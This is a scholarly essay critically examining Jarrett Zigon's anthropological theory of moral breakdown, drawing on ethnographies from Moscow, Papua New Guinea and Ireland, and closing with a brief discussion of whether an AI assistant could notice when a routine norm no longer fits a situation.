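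How much a community talks about rules is a poor guide to how much its members reflect. Alessandro Gusman found that Pentecostals in Uganda preached abstinence from sex until marriage while knowing that not everyone would comply. They addressed the rule to a whole generation that AIDS had not yet much affected, and hoped to create a "saved generation". Someone could support that campaign for years without consulting the rule when making a private decision.

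### What psychologists have counted

The computer-mouse experiment by Dotov and colleagues is about skilled activity in general. The students could not wrong anyone by steering a dot badly, so the results have no direct bearing on ethics, and Zigon can use them only to support an analogy.

Researchers who study daily life usually message people's phones at random times to ask about that moment or the time just before it. Amanda Rebar and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, did this with 105 people in Britain and Australia, six times a day for a week. Participants reported that habit had triggered 65 per cent of their actions, and that they carried out 88 per cent of all their actions habitually.

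These figures support Zigon's view that everyday conduct is mostly automatic, but they give less support to his claim that people act on their dispositions without intending to. Participants described 46 per cent of their actions as both triggered by habit and in line with their intentions. That is about seven in ten of all the actions triggered by habit.

The study didn't separate conduct towards other people from routines like brushing one's teeth, and people can think about moral questions while acting out of habit. A man who drives to his mother's house every Sunday without deciding to may spend the whole journey wondering whether to tell her that he has lost his job. He would correctly report the drive as a habit, but the study's figure would not include his moral reflection along the way.

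For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days. Each time, they asked whether the person had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Participants reported such an act in about 29 per cent of more than 13,000 responses. If those hours were typical, such acts came up in three or four hours of a twelve-hour day.

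People can find moral events in their lives far more often than a theory of rare interruptions might suggest. They also reported doing good more often than doing wrong, but heard about bad deeds more often than good ones. This fits Zigon's Muscovites, who thought of themselves as moral at a time when everyone was complaining about the nation's morals.

But noticing a moral event isn't the same as deliberating about it. Someone who held a door open at noon may have thought of it as a moral act only when prompted by the phone survey. Someone else may have heard about a politician's lie, disapproved at once and gone back to work. The method also misses much of what Zigon means by morality, since hardly anyone will report giving correct change. The true rate of moral reflection could therefore be above or below 29 per cent. The figure does show that people can easily bring moral matters to mind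 for much of the day.

In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Daniel Yudkin and colleagues (2025) analysed 369,161 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The posts dealt with such things as broken promises, breaches of privacy and bad manners, and most often with what people owe to those they have a relationship with. They are useful evidence of what makes people reflect, and most of the occasions sound like small failures in ordinary dealings, much as Zigon would expect. They can't show how common reflection is, because people post only about conduct they have already stopped to question.

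A more direct test would prompt people while they were dealing with someone else and ask whether they had just considered acting differently, and whether anything had gone wrong beforehand. It would be a serious problem for Zigon's account if many people had considered acting differently when nothing had gone wrong. But the prompt is itself an interruption. A shopkeeper who reads the question on her phone will start considering alternatives, so the researchers would have to ask about the minutes before and trust her memory of them. Das's second thoughts about Asha's "choice" suggest treating the answers with care, because people who look back on what they did, and those who write about them, can easily find a decision where there wasn't one.

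## How a moral breakdown begins and what it demands

Zigon's main illustration of a breakdown also depends on someone's memory. Aleksandra Vladimirovna, an Orthodox Christian in Moscow whose life history he recorded, told him about a time she reached the station too late to buy a ticket and boarded the train without one. If an inspector came, she could pay a 20-rouble bribe or a larger fine. No inspector came. She felt dishonest about travelling without paying, prayed about it, and eventually gave the money away.

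The story follows Zigon's sequence. Buying a ticket and finding a seat is a routine that takes no moral thought. The lack of a ticket disturbs the routine. The situation then places an *ethical demand* on the person in it, meaning roughly that it calls for a response her habits don't supply. She steps back to think about her own conduct and has to ask herself what to do about sitting there without having paid.

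But the story contains two dilemmas. As long as an inspector might appear, she has to choose between a cheap bribe and an expensive fine, which a regular traveller could do by habit. Once it is clear that nobody is coming, she has to decide what to do about a fare that no one will ask her for. The inspector who would normally have settled the matter is missing, much as a carpenter's hammer might be missing when he needs it. This second dilemma is the better example of a breakdown, and in his 2024 book Zigon describes her as perplexed at this point. The story mentions no moral hesitation when she jumped on the train, and she became troubled when no inspector came.

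All of this comes from her own later account, since Zigon wasn't there to see her hesitate. In the earlier version she could not say who had received the money. In the 2024 retelling she chats with the people sitting near her during the journey and gives the money to a beggar after getting off. These details may come from a 2010 book, to which Zigon refers readers for a fuller account. They affect how we read her motive, because she may have been responding to someone in need if the money went to a beggar, but probably wanted mainly to be rid of money she felt wasn't hers if she couldn't remember who got it.

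### Making conduct an object of thought

The idea that a person's own conduct can become an object of thought comes from Michel Foucault, who called the process *problematization*. In a passage that Zigon quotes, Foucault says that thought lets people step back from a habitual way of acting and question its meaning, conditions and goals. He calls this "freedom in relation to what one does".

Foucault mostly used the idea on a much larger scale. As *On Problematization* explains, he discussed it chiefly in his work on how the Greeks and early Christians cultivated the self. There he asked how an area of life, such as sexual conduct, became something that people felt they had to think about. Zigon applies the same idea to a few minutes on a train, which leaves out part of the explanation. An unpaid fare can trouble a passenger only where people already treat unpaid fares as a matter of honesty,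 and explaining how they came to do so would take the kind of history that Foucault studied.

Problematization supports Zigon's view that something has to prompt reflection. In *Dewey and Foucault*, Rabinow (2011) finds that both philosophers treat thinking as something that arises in a problematic situation, clarifies it and aims at some degree of resolution. But a problem need not arise by accident. The Roman philosopher Seneca, whom Foucault also studied, made his own behaviour an object of thought by reviewing it every evening, whether or not anything had gone wrong that day.

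### The ethical demand

Zigon adapted the idea of an ethical demand from the Danish philosopher Knud Ejler Løgstrup and the later work of Simon Critchley. Løgstrup starts from the observation that people constantly trust one another with some part of their lives, even in small dealings, as when a customer takes her change without counting it. He argues that this dependence creates an unspoken demand to use whatever power one has over another person for that person's good.

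The demand differs from claims under law and custom because, as McMullin stresses in *Trust in the World*, Løgstrup holds that the other person has no right to insist on it. A customer who pays with a fifty is entitled to change for a fifty. But if the shopkeeper notices that she has made the same mistake three times this week and seems confused, the ethical demand may require him to do more than give the correct change, although she could not complain if he did nothing more.

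Løgstrup's account resembles Zigon's in that people who are trusting and helping each other spontaneously don't experience a demand. They experience one only when something has gone wrong, and often the problem is that they would rather not help. "Duty enters when I am trying to wriggle out of the situation," Løgstrup writes. He says that the demand "demands that it be itself superfluous", because a person who has to feel obliged has already fallen short.

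Despite the resemblance, Løgstrup and Zigon differ greatly on what comes before the demand appears. For Løgstrup, the unreflective condition is one of trust and mercy, and reflection is second best. Zigon doesn't assume that people's unreflective habits are good. Løgstrup would also be unlikely to accept Zigon's 2024 claim that people are "most intensely relational" when they stop to think. He would expect that closeness in someone who helps without needing to think about it.

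Foucault and Løgstrup are hard to combine because they judge reflection differently. For Foucault, stepping back from one's conduct is a form of freedom and a good thing to do. For Løgstrup, a person who steps back to consider whether to help someone may be looking for a way to avoid helping. Zigon takes from Foucault the idea that reflection frees people from habit, and from Løgstrup the idea that something outside them demands reflection. He needs both because a moral breakdown requires both a demand and reflection. But he can't also keep Løgstrup's view that the best response is made without reflection.

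In 2007, Zigon called the ethical demand unconventional because it arises when a person's ordinary moral habits stop working. Løgstrup separated the demand from social norms, which gives this view some support. The syringe exchange workers in New York who bend the one-for-one rule are a good example of it.

The train story is a poor example. Aleksandra Vladimirovna was troubled by the conventional idea that an honest person pays her fare. Another convention, that a passenger can keep her money if no inspector asks for it, would presumably have excused her from paying. She had to choose between two familiar standards and took the stricter one. It is also hard to find any demand in Løgstrup's sense, because nobody on the train had their life in her hands.

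### Ignoring the demand

In Zigon's 2007 article, an event causes a moral breakdown, and the demand arises within it. In his 2024 book, the demand comes first, and a person who heeds it then experiences a breakdown.

| | 2007 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | A breakdown, and within it a demand | A demand, then a breakdown if the person heeds it |
| Reflection | The breakdown forces it | The person can carry on without it |
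| Source of the demand | The particular situation and the people involved | Another person, a situation or an event |
| What it calls for | A way back to unreflective everyday life | Thought, and care for how things are between people |

The change lets Zigon draw more on Hannah Arendt. She reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and concluded that he was thoughtless rather than demonic. She meant that he never did what she called "stop and think", which interrupts whatever a person is doing. Thoughtlessness in this sense isn't stupidity, since very intelligent people can fail to think.

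In Arendt's description, a person who stops to think becomes "two-in-one" and holds a silent conversation with herself. The conversation loosens her fixed habits of thought, so she may judge differently when she returns to what she was doing, but it doesn't give her a moral rule to apply next time. Zigon concludes that ignoring an ethical demand is a thoughtless response, and that such responses can lay the foundation for evil.

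In the 2007 version, demands arise only within breakdowns, so if Eichmann never had a breakdown, he never faced a demand and could not have ignored one. Putting the demand first lets Zigon say that Eichmann faced it and carried on. This is an improvement, but Eichmann may be a bad example. Historians have since argued that he was a far more convinced Nazi than Arendt believed. If he did think about what he was doing and approved of it, his case shows that stopping to think offers little protection by itself.

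In the book, Zigon still writes that a breakdown arises when a dissonance is "forcing one to reflect". In the same paragraph, he says both that the demand cannot be ignored and that a person can ignore it. He reconciles these claims with a point from the German philosopher Bernhard Waldenfels, who holds that even failing to respond is a kind of response. Aleksandra Vladimirovna could not avoid responding to the matter of the fare, because keeping the money would also have been a response, but she could have avoided thinking about it. The two claims are therefore consistent, but "forcing one to reflect" is too strong, because the demand forces only a response.

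If a person can decline to think, it is also less clear what a breakdown adds to the situation that could prompt one. Suppose a man across the aisle had also boarded without a ticket, met no inspector, and read his newspaper until his stop. He was in the same situation as her, but on the 2024 account she had a breakdown and he didn't, only because she heeded the demand to think. So something about her, rather than the situation, must explain why she reflected.

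Zigon mentions her faith, which is a plausible explanation. But it means that her habits already made her sensitive to dishonesty before she stopped to think, much like the attentiveness that Das finds in the neighbour who sees a hungry child. The breakdown would then depend on moral perception that was part of her routine.

Many people probably fall between these two passengers. A third passenger might think "I ought to have paid", feel uncomfortable for a moment and turn the page. He has noticed the demand, so he isn't thoughtless in the way Arendt thought Eichmann was, but he hasn't stopped to consider what else he could do. Zigon's two options, ignoring the demand or thinking about it, don't distinguish him from the man with the newspaper. It would be clearer to treat the unpaid fare as an occasion for a breakdown and the uncomfortable thought as noticing that occasion, and to keep the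 word "breakdown" for what happened to Aleksandra Vladimirovna.

### Responding before thinking

Zigon's sequence has another gap, between the disturbance and the reflection. In February 2020, Benedict Taylor-Green, a doctoral student in anthropology at Oxford, saw television footage of a doctor in Wuhan whose husband had died in the new epidemic. She ran screaming after the vehicle taking his body away, and a colleague hugged her from behind, both to comfort her and to hold her back. Taylor-Green uses the scene to criticise Zigon's 2007 theory in *To anthropology, from meat prison*.

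Taylor-Green draws on the philosopher Helmuth Plessner, who argued that people laugh or cry when a situation exceeds their ability to respond, so the body responds for them. Taylor-Green places the scream after a breakdown has begun and before any ethical reflection. In Zigon's account, a person in a breakdown steps away and works out what to do, but someone who screams is "rooted to the spot" and does neither.

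This counterexample is weaker than it looks. The doctor was overwhelmed by grief, and nothing suggests that she doubted her own conduct. Taylor-Green himself calls the scream non-moral. Zigon could reply that his theory covers moral breakdowns and that hers was not one. But the point about timing also applies to much milder cases. A shopkeeper's hand may stop over the till before he has put into words what is bothering him. That pause is part of the breakdown, and the 2007 account does not allow for it.

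The colleague is a bigger problem for Zigon. Taylor-Green thinks that nearly anyone who hears a scream close by will feel called upon to act, and the colleague, as far as a television viewer can tell, acted at once. If so, the colleague responded to an ethical demand without stopping to think about it, which Løgstrup would regard as the best possible outcome. Zigon's syringe exchange workers may often respond this way too. If such responses are common, anthropologists who look for ethics in breakdowns will miss many occasions when people treat each other well.

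Taylor-Green also objects to Zigon's method. Zigon wanted to stop anthropologists from replacing the moral views of the people they study with their own. Taylor-Green replies that this aim is itself a moral position, and that it led Zigon to keep Løgstrup's pattern of demand and response but drop Løgstrup's central idea of responsibility for the other person. Taylor-Green thinks the result excuses researchers who watch suffering in silence.

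He is right that the rule against moralising expresses a value, but a rule of method can do that and still produce accurate descriptions. The charge about silence goes too far, because a theory of how people come to reflect does not require an anthropologist who hears a scream to observe without intervening. Leaving out responsibility is a more serious problem for the theory itself. An observer can often establish that one person depends on another, whether or not the other person notices. Without considering that dependence, Zigon has no clear way to say when a demand exists.

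### Interruption and rupture

Critics more often complain that the theory takes ethics out of ordinary life. Zigon names Das and Laidlaw among those who interpreted a breakdown as a rupture of everyday life.

He replies that a breakdown interrupts what a person is doing without removing her from the situation, so she can reflect while still taking part in it. For Aleksandra Vladimirovna, it interrupted only her habit of taking a train ride for granted. She still talked to other passengers about their day and looked forward to her time away from the city while she thought about the fare.

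This answers the complaint in her case. It also brings Zigon closer to Heidegger's middle mode, in which people stay engaged in a disturbed activity. But the strongest support for the reply, the conversation with other passengers, is one of the details that differ in the retelling. Taylor-Green's example also suggests that some people do freeze. Zigon would do better to say that a breakdown sometimes, but not always, cuts people off from what is going on around them.

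The reply creates a problem, because it is harder to say where a breakdown starts when it is less disturbing. If Aleksandra Vladimirovna was chatting and worrying by turns, her reflection may have come and gone several times before she got off. Dyring and colleagues describe an alternative that fits this better. On their account, Laidlaw treats ethics as a range that runs from tacit judgment in the middle of an action to moments when people explicitly stand back from it. He can say that she reflected more at some moments than at others without having to say when she crossed from one condition into another. But he gives up Zigon's explanation of why reflection begins, which is the main attraction of Zigon's theory.

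Zigon also stretches the idea of an interruption in the other direction. He counts several colleagues' concepts as breakdowns under other names, including Joel Robbins's "moral torment", which describes long periods of moral conflict among the Urapmin of Papua New Guinea, and the "moral laboratories" of Cheryl Mattingly, who studied African American families caring for chronically ill children. A family may live with moral questions for so many years that they become a large part of everyday life rather than an interruption of it.

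### The problem of circularity

If moral reflection is the only sign of a breakdown, no case could disprove the claim that reflection begins with one. The shopper who checks labels for gelatine every week does so when nothing has gone wrong. A defender of Zigon could answer that since she stopped to think, she must have had a small breakdown, but the same answer would fit any case, so it doesn't explain why people reflect.

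The 2007 version is open to this objection in practice. It treats the breakdown as a cause of reflection, so an ethnographer could in principle look for the two separately, though reflection is usually easier to find. The problem is worse in the 2024 version, where a demand becomes a breakdown only when somebody heeds it, and heeding it means stopping to think. Reflection is then part of the definition of a breakdown, so a breakdown can't also cause it.

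Zigon can escape the circle by identifying the disturbance without asking what anyone thought about it. In the train story, anyone on the platform could have seen that Aleksandra Vladimirovna had no ticket, and anyone in the carriage could have seen that no inspector came. A researcher could look elsewhere for similar situations, in which a routine lacks its usual next step or a person has come to depend on someone who would rather not help. The shopkeeper's hand stopping over the till would also be useful evidence, because an observer can see it before the shopkeeper explains anything.

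The claim could then be tested. A researcher could ask passengers with and without tickets what they had thought about during the journey. If those who had paid thought about honesty as often as those who hadn't, the missing ticket would not explain much. Zigon would also have to accept counterexamples. The shopper who checks labels would be a case of moral reflection without a disturbance, and he could no longer redescribe her as having had a breakdown. He would be left with the weaker claim that disturbances make moral reflection more likely. The man with the newspaper would also count as evidence of how often people in such a situation carry on as they were.

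## How people respond, and whether they return to routine

In Zigon's model, someone who has stopped to think about what to do mainly wants to get on with everyday life. His 2007 article describes ethics as a tactic for getting out of a breakdown. Once it works, the person goes back to dealing with others unreflectively, though the episode has slightly changed their habits.

This sets a low standard for ethics, because the model fits honest and dishonest responses equally well, without ranking the honest ones higher. Suppose a customer has overpaid and the shopkeeper feels uneasy about the extra money. He can end the unease by pointing out the mistake or by telling himself that she can afford it. Either response lets him serve the next customer, and either may shift his habits a little, towards speaking up or towards keeping quiet.

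Zigon sums up the effort to return to routine with a maxim from the French philosopher Alain Badiou, "Keep Going!" Badiou uses it to urge people thrown out of their ordinary lives by an event, such as a revolution or falling in love, to stay faithful to that event. Zigon applies it to people trying to get their ordinary lives back, which is nearly the opposite advice. The phrase also appears in his 2024 book, where he writes that Germans under the Nazis had to adopt new moral habits to "dispositionally keep going". Many of them did so without thinking, which is what worried Arendt. So people can keep going, and even change their habits, without doing ethics in Zigon's sense.

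### Judgment after the return

In Zigon's 2024 version, thinking during a breakdown doesn't give a person a rule to bring back, and the person can "judge anew" only after returning to everyday life. Zigon draws here on Arendt, who holds that thought takes the form of judgment in daily activity, as the ability to tell right from wrong or beautiful from ugly. He compares the return to a modest rebirth, after which the person's world makes sense "for now".

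This helps explain how a breakdown can change people who could not say what they had learned from it. Teresa, the Vancouver drug user who offered Zigon aspirin and acid in her new apartment, had spent a long time working at a chocolate café in the Downtown Eastside. Zigon thinks this work helped her work through the demands she faced as a drug user. He doesn't report any decision she made or lesson she drew. His evidence that she had regained an understanding of her world is how easily she made him feel welcome, though he wasn't quite a friend.

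But fresh judgment can't all wait until the person has returned to routine. Getting out of a breakdown usually requires a decision, and deciding that one ought to own up or hand back the money is already a judgment. Zigon could say instead that thinking settles the case at hand, and that its effect on how the person sees other cases appears only later. That would preserve most of what he takes from Arendt.

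### A loan to a former husband

Aleksandra Vladimirovna, who gave away the train fare she hadn't paid, also lent money to the husband who had left her. Afterwards she said that she was "still grumbling inside", so deciding to lend the money had not settled how she felt about it.

Zigon could say that she was still in a breakdown, which would mean that a breakdown can outlast the act that was supposed to end it. Or he could say that she had gone back to her routine and that the grumbling was now part of it. His idea of existential comfort allows this, since people can be absorbed in their lives while anxious, and presumably while resentful too. Her remark fits both descriptions, so to choose between them an ethnographer would need to know whether the grumbling ever made her reconsider the loan.

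A loan also leaves more unfinished than a gift to a stranger. The husband might repay it, forget it or ask for more, and each time she would have to deal with someone who had hurt her. If she believed that a Christian should give willingly, her resentment could itself become a moral problem. Løgstrup would probably have agreed that something was missing, because he thought people respond best when they help without needing to feel obliged. The word "tactic" fits what a passenger does about a fare on a single journey, but it fits a former marriage less well because one act rarely settles what two people owe each other.

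### Constant self-examination among the Urapmin

The idea that people return to routine is harder to apply to the Urapmin, a group of about 390 people in the West Sepik Province of Papua New Guinea. The whole community converted within about a year in the late 1970s to a charismatic form of Christianity centred on the gifts of the Holy Spirit. When Robbins began fieldwork there in 1991, they believed that Jesus might return at any moment to judge them, and that their religion forbade anger, envy and strong desire as well as theft and murder (Robbins 2007, *Between Reproduction and Freedom*).

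Moral danger was therefore almost everywhere. A walk to the garden could lead someone to covet the crops along the path. A parent might scold a child in anger. Even picking up a gift from the floor, instead of taking it from the giver's hand, was a moral failure. Leaders lectured in the village plazas as people woke up, and church services took place at least three times a week.

Robbins traces this vigilance to a conflict between two moralities. The older one values making and keeping relationships. Under it, people can show some wilfulness, such as pushing someone to start a garden together, because new relationships begin that way, but they must also honour the relationships they already have. Christianity, as the Urapmin understand it, values an individual self that is fit for salvation. Their new religion gives them little guidance on organising village life, and they still live by gardening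 and hunting together, so they could not simply drop the older morality.

| What someone does | In the older morality | In Urapmin Christianity |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes another person to start a garden together | Good in moderation, because it creates a relationship | Sinful, because it imposes one's will and may cause anger |
| Gives a gift to a relative | Good, because it honours an existing relationship | Suspect, because relatives who got nothing may feel angry or envious |
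| Stays out of marriage negotiations and the founding of villages | Selfish or weak | Good, because it avoids occasions for anger |

When people fail to live as good Christians, they confess to a pastor or deacon and then take part in a "Spirit dance". The Holy Spirit possesses the dancers and fights to throw the sins out of their bodies, until they collapse on the church floor, free of them. Robbins says that this returns people to a neutral starting point, from which they try again to live as good Christians. They do this largely by watching themselves for anger and desire. The ritual relieves the individual without settling whether relationships or salvation should come first, and preparing for confession teaches people to notice more faults. It therefore probably helps to prolong the conflict, although an ethical tactic ought to end the breakdown.

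Zigon counts this kind of moral torment as a long breakdown. It could also be a long series of short ones, each about a particular gift or quarrel. Either way, these people return to a routine that already consists of moral reflection, which Zigon's model does not provide for. Robbins doubts that cultures naturally tend towards equilibrium. In his view, the Urapmin could regain the comfort of settled routine only by abandoning Christianity, interpreting it in a way that values relationships, or reorganising their society around individuals. He saw no sign of any of these.

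Most of this reflection concerns whether people live up to their standards, but they sometimes revise the standards too. Robbins listened to a long discussion after church about shame, which the Urapmin generally regard as sinful. Shame was keeping most young women from preaching. While still in the middle of this conflict, the people there began to distinguish good shame, which someone feels when caught doing wrong, from bad shame, which makes someone afraid to do what they should.

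### Conflicting values or breakdown

Robbins uses the Urapmin to argue for a general explanation of when people reflect. In his earlier work, he looked for morality mainly where people know they are choosing. By 2007 he also accepts a "morality of reproduction", in which people follow well-established norms without much thought, and contrasts it with a "morality of freedom", in which they know they are choosing. This resembles Zigon's distinction between morality and ethics, but Robbins explains the shift from one kind of morality to the other by the state of a culture's values.

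Robbins combines two theorists. The French anthropologist Louis Dumont thought that every culture ranks its values and confines the lower-ranking ones to particular settings. For example, Western parents try to treat their children equally at home, while the market rewards people for being different. The German sociologist Max Weber thought that the values governing areas such as politics, religion and art would always conflict. Robbins thinks each is right about some situations. People reproduce a ranking when it is settled, but when two values compete for first place, they know they have to choose between them.

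Zigon and Robbins debated this in the journal *Ethnos* in 2009, in an exchange that includes Zigon's reply, *Phenomenological anthropology and morality*. Phenomenology is the study of how people experience things, and Zigon's explanation starts from the experience of individuals. In another article, *Morality and personal experience*, he draws a moral portrait of one Moscow man and treats breakdowns as the main context for the experiences that shape a person's morality. Robbins regards values as part of a culture's structure, so an anthropologist can identify a conflict between them without relying on anyone's account of a particular crisis.

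Zigon returns to the debate in a 2024 discussion of moral traditions, where he argues that most people in most times and places have had to cope with inconsistent moral expectations. Modern life may make the inconsistencies more obvious than they are in small societies, but that doesn't mean small societies lack them. If he is right, a conflict between values can't by itself explain why someone starts to reflect at a particular moment, because the conflict was already there.

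Robbins has a good answer to this, because he is mainly explaining why some communities reflect so much more than others. Icy roads explain why January has more accidents, while a driver's sudden braking explains one of them. Similarly, competing values could make moral questions frequent, and a particular gift or insult could prompt one, so the two theories fit together fairly well. Robbins's theory also avoids some of the circularity in Zigon's, because an observer can show that two moralities judge the same gift differently before finding out whether the gift troubled anyone.

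The evidence that competing values cause the vigilance is weaker. Robbins argues that charismatic Protestantism alone can't explain it, because many other strict Protestants worry about some parts of life, such as sex, but treat their work as routine. However, he doesn't examine any of those communities in detail. People who expect the Last Judgment at any moment and hear several sermons a week about their sins might watch themselves closely even if they had only one set of values. The older Urapmin morality held relationships as its single highest value, yet people still worried about how to balance wilfulness with respect for existing ties. So people can face hard choices about how to serve one value, even when no other value competes with it.

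Scherz draws on both theories to study how attitudes changed over decades in a country where more and more people had to decide how to treat a pregnant daughter.

### Unmarried mothers in Ireland

*'You aren't the first and you won't be the last'* (Scherz 2010) compares the pregnancies of two sisters in the rural west of Ireland. Moira became pregnant in 1988, when she was unmarried. She told nobody, not even her boyfriend, until she bled heavily and feared she would lose the baby. When she told her parents, her mother, Margaret, suggested adoption and wanted her out of the country before anyone found out. A month later Moira took the ferry to England, six months pregnant and alone. In 2000 her younger sister Nora, also unmarried, gave birth in the local hospital with her boyfriend beside her. The family came to celebrate, and a brother wrote a poem.

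Moira's news was a shock, but Scherz doesn't treat it as the moment Margaret's morality changed. The family already had a way of dealing with such news, which was to hide it. The case is useful for Zigon's account because it shows that a family can go through a crisis while its moral routine keeps working. The routine was cruel to Moira, and it worked partly because she had to leave.

Margaret changed in 1999, over a different daughter. Eileen planned to marry a divorced man whose first marriage the Catholic Church had not annulled, so the Church would not recognise the new marriage. Margaret went on a pilgrimage to Medjugorje, in Bosnia, and prayed that Eileen would call off the wedding. Kneeling in the church there, she felt she heard a voice from heaven and realised that she was the one who had to change. She ran out crying with relief, made peace with Eileen and went to the wedding, though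 she never became entirely happy about it.

Scherz divides the story into four moments: an established morality, a break that makes it a problem, a period of greater freedom, and a new established morality. Before Medjugorje, Margaret cared more about appearing to have raised chaste daughters than about accepting them with mercy. Afterwards she reversed these priorities, and she already held the new ones when Nora became pregnant. This is the altered return that Zigon describes, and it is easier to see here than in the case of Aleksandra Vladimirovna's loan because Margaret faced a similar situation twice.

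Scherz doubts that ethical work has to involve conscious deliberation, as it does in Zigon's account of people working out what to do. Margaret had gone into the church wanting her daughter to change, and the possibility of changing herself seems to have come to her together with the answer. Zigon's 2024 book partly accounts for her experience. It borrows Heidegger's idea of a call of conscience that comes "from me, and yet over me", which is close to how she described the voice. Her experience fits less well with Zigon's claim that the person in a breakdown holds a silent conversation with herself.

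Margaret told Scherz this story in 2001, and people who describe a religious turning point often make it sound more sudden than it was. She had worried about Eileen's wedding enough to take the problem to Bosnia, so she may have done some of the thinking before she knelt down. The objection still has force, because Zigon's test for a breakdown requires considering alternatives for oneself, and weeks of thinking about what is wrong with a daughter do not meet that test.

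Scherz infers the link from Eileen's wedding to Nora's baby. The inference is plausible, but Ireland had changed a great deal in the twelve years between the two pregnancies. The share of babies born outside marriage rose from 5 per cent in 1980 to 31 per cent in 1999, although the early figure is probably too low because families hid so many births. The state had paid an allowance to unmarried mothers since 1973. The economy boomed in the 1990s, so losing the neighbours' good opinion did a family less harm. Scandals also damaged the clergy's authority, beginning in 1992, when the Bishop of Galway resigned after it emerged that he had a son.

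Even priests adjusted without any change in official teaching. One told Scherz that in the confessional he had to call artificial contraception a sin and forgive it. After confession, he often advised people to decide for themselves whether it was a sin in their case, and together they would usually conclude that contraception was their best choice.

Scherz argues that such trends made new choices possible, and that thousands of private decisions like Margaret's then added up to a new public morality. The trends didn't determine what any particular mother would do. But Scherz followed only four unmarried mothers and their families, so her study can't show how much of the national change came about through turning points like Margaret's. Some of it probably happened without them. Most of the younger people she met had stopped going to church or went only for their children's sake, and those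 who grew up with unmarried mothers among their neighbours would not have had to overcome the shame their parents felt. A society's moral routines can change because one generation replaces another, as well as because people come back from breakdowns with different habits.

### The objection to return as a goal

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2021), published in the collection *Technology Ethics in Action*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti objects to the return to routine as a goal. She agrees with Zigon that moments of breakdown are important. But she thinks he treats ethics as a way to revise beliefs so that people can stop questioning them again, whereas philosophers want to keep examining and revising them.

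A carpenter whose hammer breaks has good reason to want it working again, but returning to routine after a moral breakdown may be wrong. *And Then the Hammer Broke* (2024), an essay on machine vision and ethics, imagines a soldier who kills for his nation without seeing what he is doing. A breakdown may make him see it, but he may also "fix the hammer and continue hammering". His conscience would then have troubled him only until he found a way to ignore it. In Zigon's 2007 terms, this would be a successful tactic because it returned him to his routine.

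Zigon can reply that he is describing, not recommending, what people in a breakdown try to do. That is a fair defence of the 2007 article but a weaker one of the 2024 book, where he calls existential comfort "the aim of ethics" and offers his theory as a better guide to present-day problems than the established schools of moral philosophy.

Zigon can also argue that returning to routine doesn't settle a question for good. He quotes Arendt's remark that people have to make up their minds anew each time they meet a difficulty. Since thinking leaves them with no rule, they can't treat their last answer as final. This is closer to Bietti's position than she suggests. In the method she describes, which the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, people also move between intuitions and considered judgments until the two fit together for the time being. But Zigon doesn't explain what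 would make a person notice the next difficulty, and a soldier who has made peace with killing may find it easier to keep killing.

Closing a moral question is sometimes right, too. Nobody would want Margaret to reconsider whether to welcome each new grandchild. The Urapmin show that constantly leaving moral questions open can be a burden, though they mostly examine themselves, while Bietti asks people to examine their standards. Whether returning to routine is good depends on the routine and whom it harms. Zigon can't easily say this, because his idea of embodied morality doesn't distinguish good routines from bad ones.

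Zigon's strongest answer, in his 2024 book, is that a breakdown "opens the possibility for political action", because stepping back from a habit lets people criticise both themselves and the world they learned it from. He adds that ethics always implies a politics, and that people never finish the work of justice, since each success creates new chances for injustice.

Zigon's example comes from the Czech dissident Václav Havel, who wrote in 1978 about a greengrocer under communist rule. The greengrocer puts a sign in his window saying "Workers of the world, unite!" and doesn't care what it means. On Zigon's reading, Havel is less concerned with whether the man takes the sign down than with what he does next. He could go to unsanctioned concerts and plays, or join neighbours dealing with some local problem. Zigon believes activities like these eventually led to the Velvet Revolution of 1989.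 This account leaves out a great deal, including Moscow's decision not to intervene, but it shows how someone could keep one routine going while helping to change the conditions behind it.

Still, Zigon only says that a breakdown makes political action possible. He doesn't explain why some people take it up when most return to routine. Those who take it up are also poor examples of a return. At a conference in Denver in 2013, he met campaigners against the war on drugs, among them an organisation of mothers whose children had died of overdoses. These women had stayed faithful to what had interrupted their lives, which is much closer to what Badiou means by keeping going, and had not gone back to the lives they had before. Zigon can use them as evidence that breakdowns lead to politics only if he gives up the claim that ethics aims at a return to unquestioned routine.

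## Whether an AI system can notice a moral breakdown

Suppose the shopkeeper kept quiet about the fifty and gave the customer change for a twenty. That evening the till is thirty over, and he asks an AI assistant how to enter the surplus in his books. A competent assistant tells him to record it as a cash difference. A more perceptive one also notices that the money may belong to a customer, and asks whether he remembers anyone who could have overpaid. A human bookkeeper might also feel uneasy about helping him keep the money.

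These responses require different abilities. To give the standard answer, the assistant has to follow tacit norms, such as the one that a bookkeeping question calls for bookkeeping advice. To ask about the customer, it has to detect that the usual norm no longer fits the case. The situation makes the uneasy bookkeeper question her own conduct, as the unpaid fare did for Aleksandra Vladimirovna. An assistant can't choose sensibly between helping and prompting reflection unless it can detect that a routine has failed. It is less clear whether the assistant also has to be capable of unease.

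### Zigon's condition for an ethical machine

In *Can Machines Be Ethical?* (2019, in the *Social Research* special issue *Persons Without Qualities*), Zigon argues that a machine could legitimately count as ethical only if it were capable of "empathic attunement", an early version of the continual adjustment to others that his 2024 book describes. Most writers on data ethics instead want to draw up principles or rules for the technology.

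The essay builds on Hubert Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence, which he began in the 1960s, when researchers were trying to program intelligence as explicit facts and rules. He argued that people know what matters in a situation because they have bodies and are at home in a world, and that no list of facts could replace this familiarity. The argument also applies to ethics, since a machine with a rule about keeping promises would need a list of excuses for breaking them, which Dreyfus gives as an example of a list nobody could complete.

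This is a strong argument against writing ethics down as rules, but large language models learn from enormous amounts of text rather than from a list of excuses. Dreyfus considered neural networks, which also learn from examples, but doubted that one would generalise as people do unless it shared their needs, emotions and kind of body. Language models make that doubt harder to sustain, since they have no bodies and can usually tell that a sick child excuses a missed lunch while a good television programme doesn't. Zigon's conclusion therefore holds only if attunement is more than recognising what a situation calls for.

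Zigon's 2024 book approaches this question through what he calls algorithmic "justice". In the United States, mandatory minimum laws fix many drug sentences in advance, typically at five or ten years for a first offence. A judge has to impose the term even on someone who unknowingly drove a friend to a drug deal. Zigon calls this a perfect example of algorithmic justice, although legislators wrote the rule and human judges apply it. He is criticizing any procedure that decides a case before anyone has looked at it, whether or not it runs on a computer.

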